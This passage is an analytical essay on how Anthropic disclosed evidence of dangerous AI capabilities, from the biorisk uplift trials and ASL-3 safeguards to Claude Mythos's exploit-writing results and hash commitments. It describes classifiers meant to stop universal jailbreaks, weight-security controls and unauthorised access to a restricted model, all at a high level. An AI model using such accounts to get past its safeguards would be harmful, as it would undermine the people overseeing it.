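1a3orn's standard is demanding, but the basic point is right. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the pathogens, the questions and the model's answers, but a much weaker one for withholding the number of participants, whether there was a comparison group and how uncertain the result was, because those facts hardly help an attacker.

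At first, outside experts added few details. In December 2023, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been testing leading models since February and had run controlled experiments, but his statement was also only a high-level summary. A year later, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, meaning that people did slightly better with the model than with other tools such as the internet. It hadn't said how many people took part or what expertise they had, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the result was statistically significant. Studies by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, had found no significant uplift.

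Peppin and colleagues concluded that existing language models posed no immediate biological risk, though they called it irresponsible to dismiss the future risk. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, AI companies with an interest in how strictly governments regulate models. Small studies can also miss a real effect. Still, Anthropic had made it hard to show that Peppin and colleagues were wrong.

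### What Anthropic published in 2025

Anthropic was considerably more open in September 2025, when it described several kinds of evidence in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* and supported a norm of developers publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests. It had already applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

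One piece of evidence was a SecureBio test on solving problems in virology laboratories. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. A good score on written questions doesn't show that a model would help a beginner, so Anthropic also ran trials with people. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

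In a 2024 laboratory pilot, by contrast, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift from Claude. Eight people tried basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that practical skills that are hard to put into words may be less of an obstacle than many people think. It acknowledged that the trial was too small to settle much.

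Anthropic published these results without test questions or plans, which suggests that it could have told the public more in 2023 about how it produced its evidence. The risk of speeding up the AI race was probably small. A score above expert level advertises Claude's abilities, and the article opened by describing how biologists were using the model. But models from OpenAI and Google had been scored on the same virology test, so rivals didn't need Anthropic to tell them what was possible.

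### The larger laboratory study

Anthropic also said it was co-sponsoring a bigger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the study, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind without their safety filters. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged their work didn't know which group each participant was in.

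The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
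| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference is too small to mean anything. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without it.

Hong and colleagues did find signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further through the steps of most tasks, and those who grew cells successfully tended to do so sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule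 out a moderate one.

The study was also a good model for publishing sensitive research. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security approved publication after assessing the risks. The board wasn't fully independent, because the Forum and the study's other main funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on it. But the results were published even though they made the danger look smaller than many experts had expected.

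Publishing the findings seems to have helped people agree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results. They saw each other's forecasts at the same time, so the results may not explain all of the change.

### How the 2023 forecast held up

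Amodei's estimate of two to three years meant some time between July 2025 and July 2026. He was largely right about knowledge. Anthropic's own results support this, as does another study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

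The claim that AI would supply "all the missing pieces" looks premature for the summer of 2025, when knowing more about biology hadn't yet made beginners much better at laboratory work. In the laboratory study, models frequently gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

That doesn't refute the forecast. Amodei had predicted only a substantial risk, and only if developers failed to add safeguards. They did add them, so the absence of an attack wouldn't show he was wrong. The study also tested beginners, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The study ended in August 2025, when almost a year of Amodei's forecast period remained and AI companies were still releasing stronger models.

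## Announcing a dangerous ability together with restrictions

When Anthropic warned about biological weapons in 2023, it asked the public to accept its conclusion without the evidence. Its later warnings came with model restrictions that outsiders could at least see. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards in May 2025. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access.

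### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Under the RSP, Anthropic may have to act publicly on a test result. Version 2.2, in force when Opus 4 came out, set capability thresholds and listed the safeguards a model needed once it reached one. Anthropic also promised to release key materials about its testing and deployment decisions, with sensitive information removed, so it couldn't strengthen its safeguards without disclosing why.

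The relevant threshold for Opus 4 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model with this ability needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed the threshold, and apply these safeguards, unless testing shows that the model is well below it. The company doesn't have to prove first that the model is dangerous. Anthropic expected that it might be unable to show either for a long time, and if the rule had required proof of danger, its safeguards would have been weaker during that time.

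According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers thought it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections without having determined that Opus 4 needed them, and said it might return to the older safeguards if the model turned out not to need the new ones. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't certain of a severe biological risk but hadn't ruled one out.

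Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how exactly Anthropic had reached this judgement. The question was fair, because the later laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners. Anthropic's wording has also varied. In February 2026 Anthropic described its most powerful models as having the ability outright, but two months later it made the better-supported statement that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold.

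### What Anthropic disclosed about ASL-3

The safeguards against misuse rely mainly on classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of harmful content. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic focused on these because an amateur would need help with many steps over a long period. It also pays people who report such jailbreaks and can exempt vetted users from some of the blocking.

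A second set of safeguards protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any classifiers. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. For example, a second person must approve any employee's access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

Anthropic described these measures in some detail and admitted gaps. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and the security standard didn't aim to stop the most capable state attackers. But Anthropic withheld the specific threats it had prioritised, to avoid "inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". It said only that building such weapons requires knowledge and skill, that attempts often fail and that there are usually steps where people get stuck. This seems a sensible limit on what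 to publish, since other developers could discuss the threats privately through the Frontier Model Forum.

Anthropic said it published to advance public discussion of how to develop frontier AI safely and, according to the announcement, to help other companies building similar protections. It didn't discuss how publishing might affect the pace of the AI race. Publishing a safeguard probably does little to speed up the race, although a rival that copies the safeguard may feel able to release a strong model sooner.

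### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. Version 2.2 of the RSP had no threshold for cyberattacks, partly because the same abilities might help defenders, and in it Anthropic committed only to "ongoing assessment". The company had adopted a new version by April 2026, but said it did not restrict Mythos because of the policy's requirements.

One reading in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* was that the RSP had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might just have been responding to a specific danger. Both can be true, since the RSP, a policy about catastrophic risk, didn't require restrictions on a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell freely. Another post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accuses the company of explaining too late how the model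 changed its assessment of risk. Anthropic published that explanation on 7 April, when many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner hasn't allowed. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines an attack to one part of the program, so these exploits wouldn't necessarily take over a fully protected browser.

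More than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of those. They said they wanted to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would do the same. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

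The restrictions were aimed at misuse. They clearly weren't meant to keep rivals from learning what Mythos could do, because Google had access and develops models that compete with Claude. Anthropic also argued that these new abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". That advice risked speeding up the race, as did similar advice Amodei gave the Senate in 2023.

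Anthropic could publish more about software than about biology because a software maker can fix a flaw, after which the details do less harm. Some of what it published immediately was still useful to attackers. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Defenders without access to Mythos needed to know this, and Anthropic had no way to tell only them.

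### How the hash commitments work

Anthropic acknowledged that withholding details made some of its claims hard to verify. Its partial remedy was the hash commitment, which works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a document that describes a flaw or contains an exploit.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3, a public mathematical function that turns any file into a short code. Changing one character of the document produces a completely different code.
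3. It publishes the code and privately reports the flaw to whoever maintains the software.
4. It publishes the document when the disclosure process ends, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw.
5. Anyone can run the published document through SHA-3. If the result matches the earlier code, the document hasn't changed.

The codes are 224 bits long. Finding an input that produces a given code would take about 2²²⁴ guesses, so publishing the code doesn't reveal the flaw. Anthropic could cheat only by preparing two different documents with the same code and later publishing whichever suited it. That would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or 5 followed by 33 zeros, which is also far beyond any computer.

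Until Anthropic publishes the document, the code proves very little, because the files could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out. If the published document matches the code, that proves Anthropic had the document by the date it published the code. Other experts still have to check that the flaw is real and serious, and the match can't show that Mythos found it without human help.

The commitments also covered only a small part of the claim, since Anthropic published 15 codes but said it had found thousands of serious flaws. As evidence for the rest, it said security contractors had reviewed a sample of 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic was paying these contractors, but their job included filtering out bad reports.

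### Whether the leap was real

A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some people in cybersecurity considered the wider reaction overblown. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin estimated a 50% chance that they had been.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. A combined score from about 15 benchmarks put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

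Anthropic's later results support the same conclusion. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. Mythos got its own code to run in 21 cases, and no other model did so in the same set-up. Anthropic tested the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the records.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing was paying for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in exploiting flaws was large but the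 practical gain in finding them was unclear.

### What rivals did next

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that questions about cybersecurity or biology would go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards lifted. The release was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models safely, though it came sooner than "eventually" suggested. It also came about three and a half months after Anthropic staff began using Mythos widely, which is close to the four months of restraint that Amodei later claimed.

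OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported that a cyber version of it seemed as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. The Mythos announcement can't plausibly have caused that ability, because developing a frontier model takes months. At most, the announcement influenced how OpenAI packaged and promoted the model.

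The Chinese company Z.ai had more time to react. In August it announced GLM-5.3, gave access first to selected security partners and published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in open-source projects. That looks a lot like Anthropic's approach. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But Epoch AI had already warned that the best models were close to the maximum on that test. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%.

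Z.ai said the cyber abilities emerged late in training. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese companies as deliberately tuning their models for cyber tasks. If Axios is right, Anthropic may have encouraged them by showing how much attention such abilities attract. The companies also had other reasons, and we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered. Testimony from people who knew the companies' plans would be better evidence, like Reuters's account of OpenAI in 2022.

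### How much time defenders got

Anybody can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open models take to catch up with closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI compared them with models released before Mythos, so its estimate couldn't show how soon open models would reproduce the latest jump in capability.

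In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months and ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. If an open equivalent of Mythos Preview followed its announcement by that long, it would arrive in October or November 2026. Cheng and colleagues had guessed in May that such models would be widely available within six to 12 months. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

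These estimates of how long the head start lasts can't show whether the announcement shortened it, because nobody knows how quickly open models would have improved without the announcement. Restricting access didn't guarantee even the initial head start. According to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026), a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

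### What governments did next

Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the danger, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called Mythos the first model to "trigger panic" in Washington. The announcement clearly made the subject more urgent, but Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cited a source who said a federal framework for testing AI was already in preparation before Mythos.

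In an executive order on 2 June, the US government asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that lobbying had cut this from 90 days. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The second order came three days after Fable 5's release, so the release is a more likely trigger than the April announcement.

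The government also wanted to use the model it was restricting. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* described officials resisting wider access while the National Security Agency had the model. This is good evidence that the findings made governments want control of powerful AI, but much weaker evidence that they led any government to build stronger AI sooner. The controls did prompt an argument for moving faster. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that too many rules were "how you lose the AI race".

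### Marketing and imitation

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The company had a commercial motive, because calling a product too dangerous to sell freely is a good way to attract customers. Axios found large companies and governments pressing for access, and Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants once their credits ran out. But Anthropic also gave up general sales of its best model for two months, and outside tests supported its main claim about exploits.

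The charge that the announcement invited imitation is more serious. Anthropic's best reply is that it never explicitly trained Mythos to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which every leading company was pursuing. AISI's measurements support this. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. OpenAI reached nearly the same point in the same month, which is probably the clearest sign that others would have got there without any announcement.

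That reply answers the claim that Anthropic gave its rivals the ability, but it is weaker on timing. A company whose models are improving generally is more likely to concentrate on cyberattacks after seeing a rival's results. The defenders' head start was only about six or seven months, so if the announcement brought an open equivalent forward by two months, they lost roughly a third of their time. Anthropic could have reduced that risk by briefing its partners privately, but then the many organisations outside Project Glasswing would have had no warning that they needed to patch faster.
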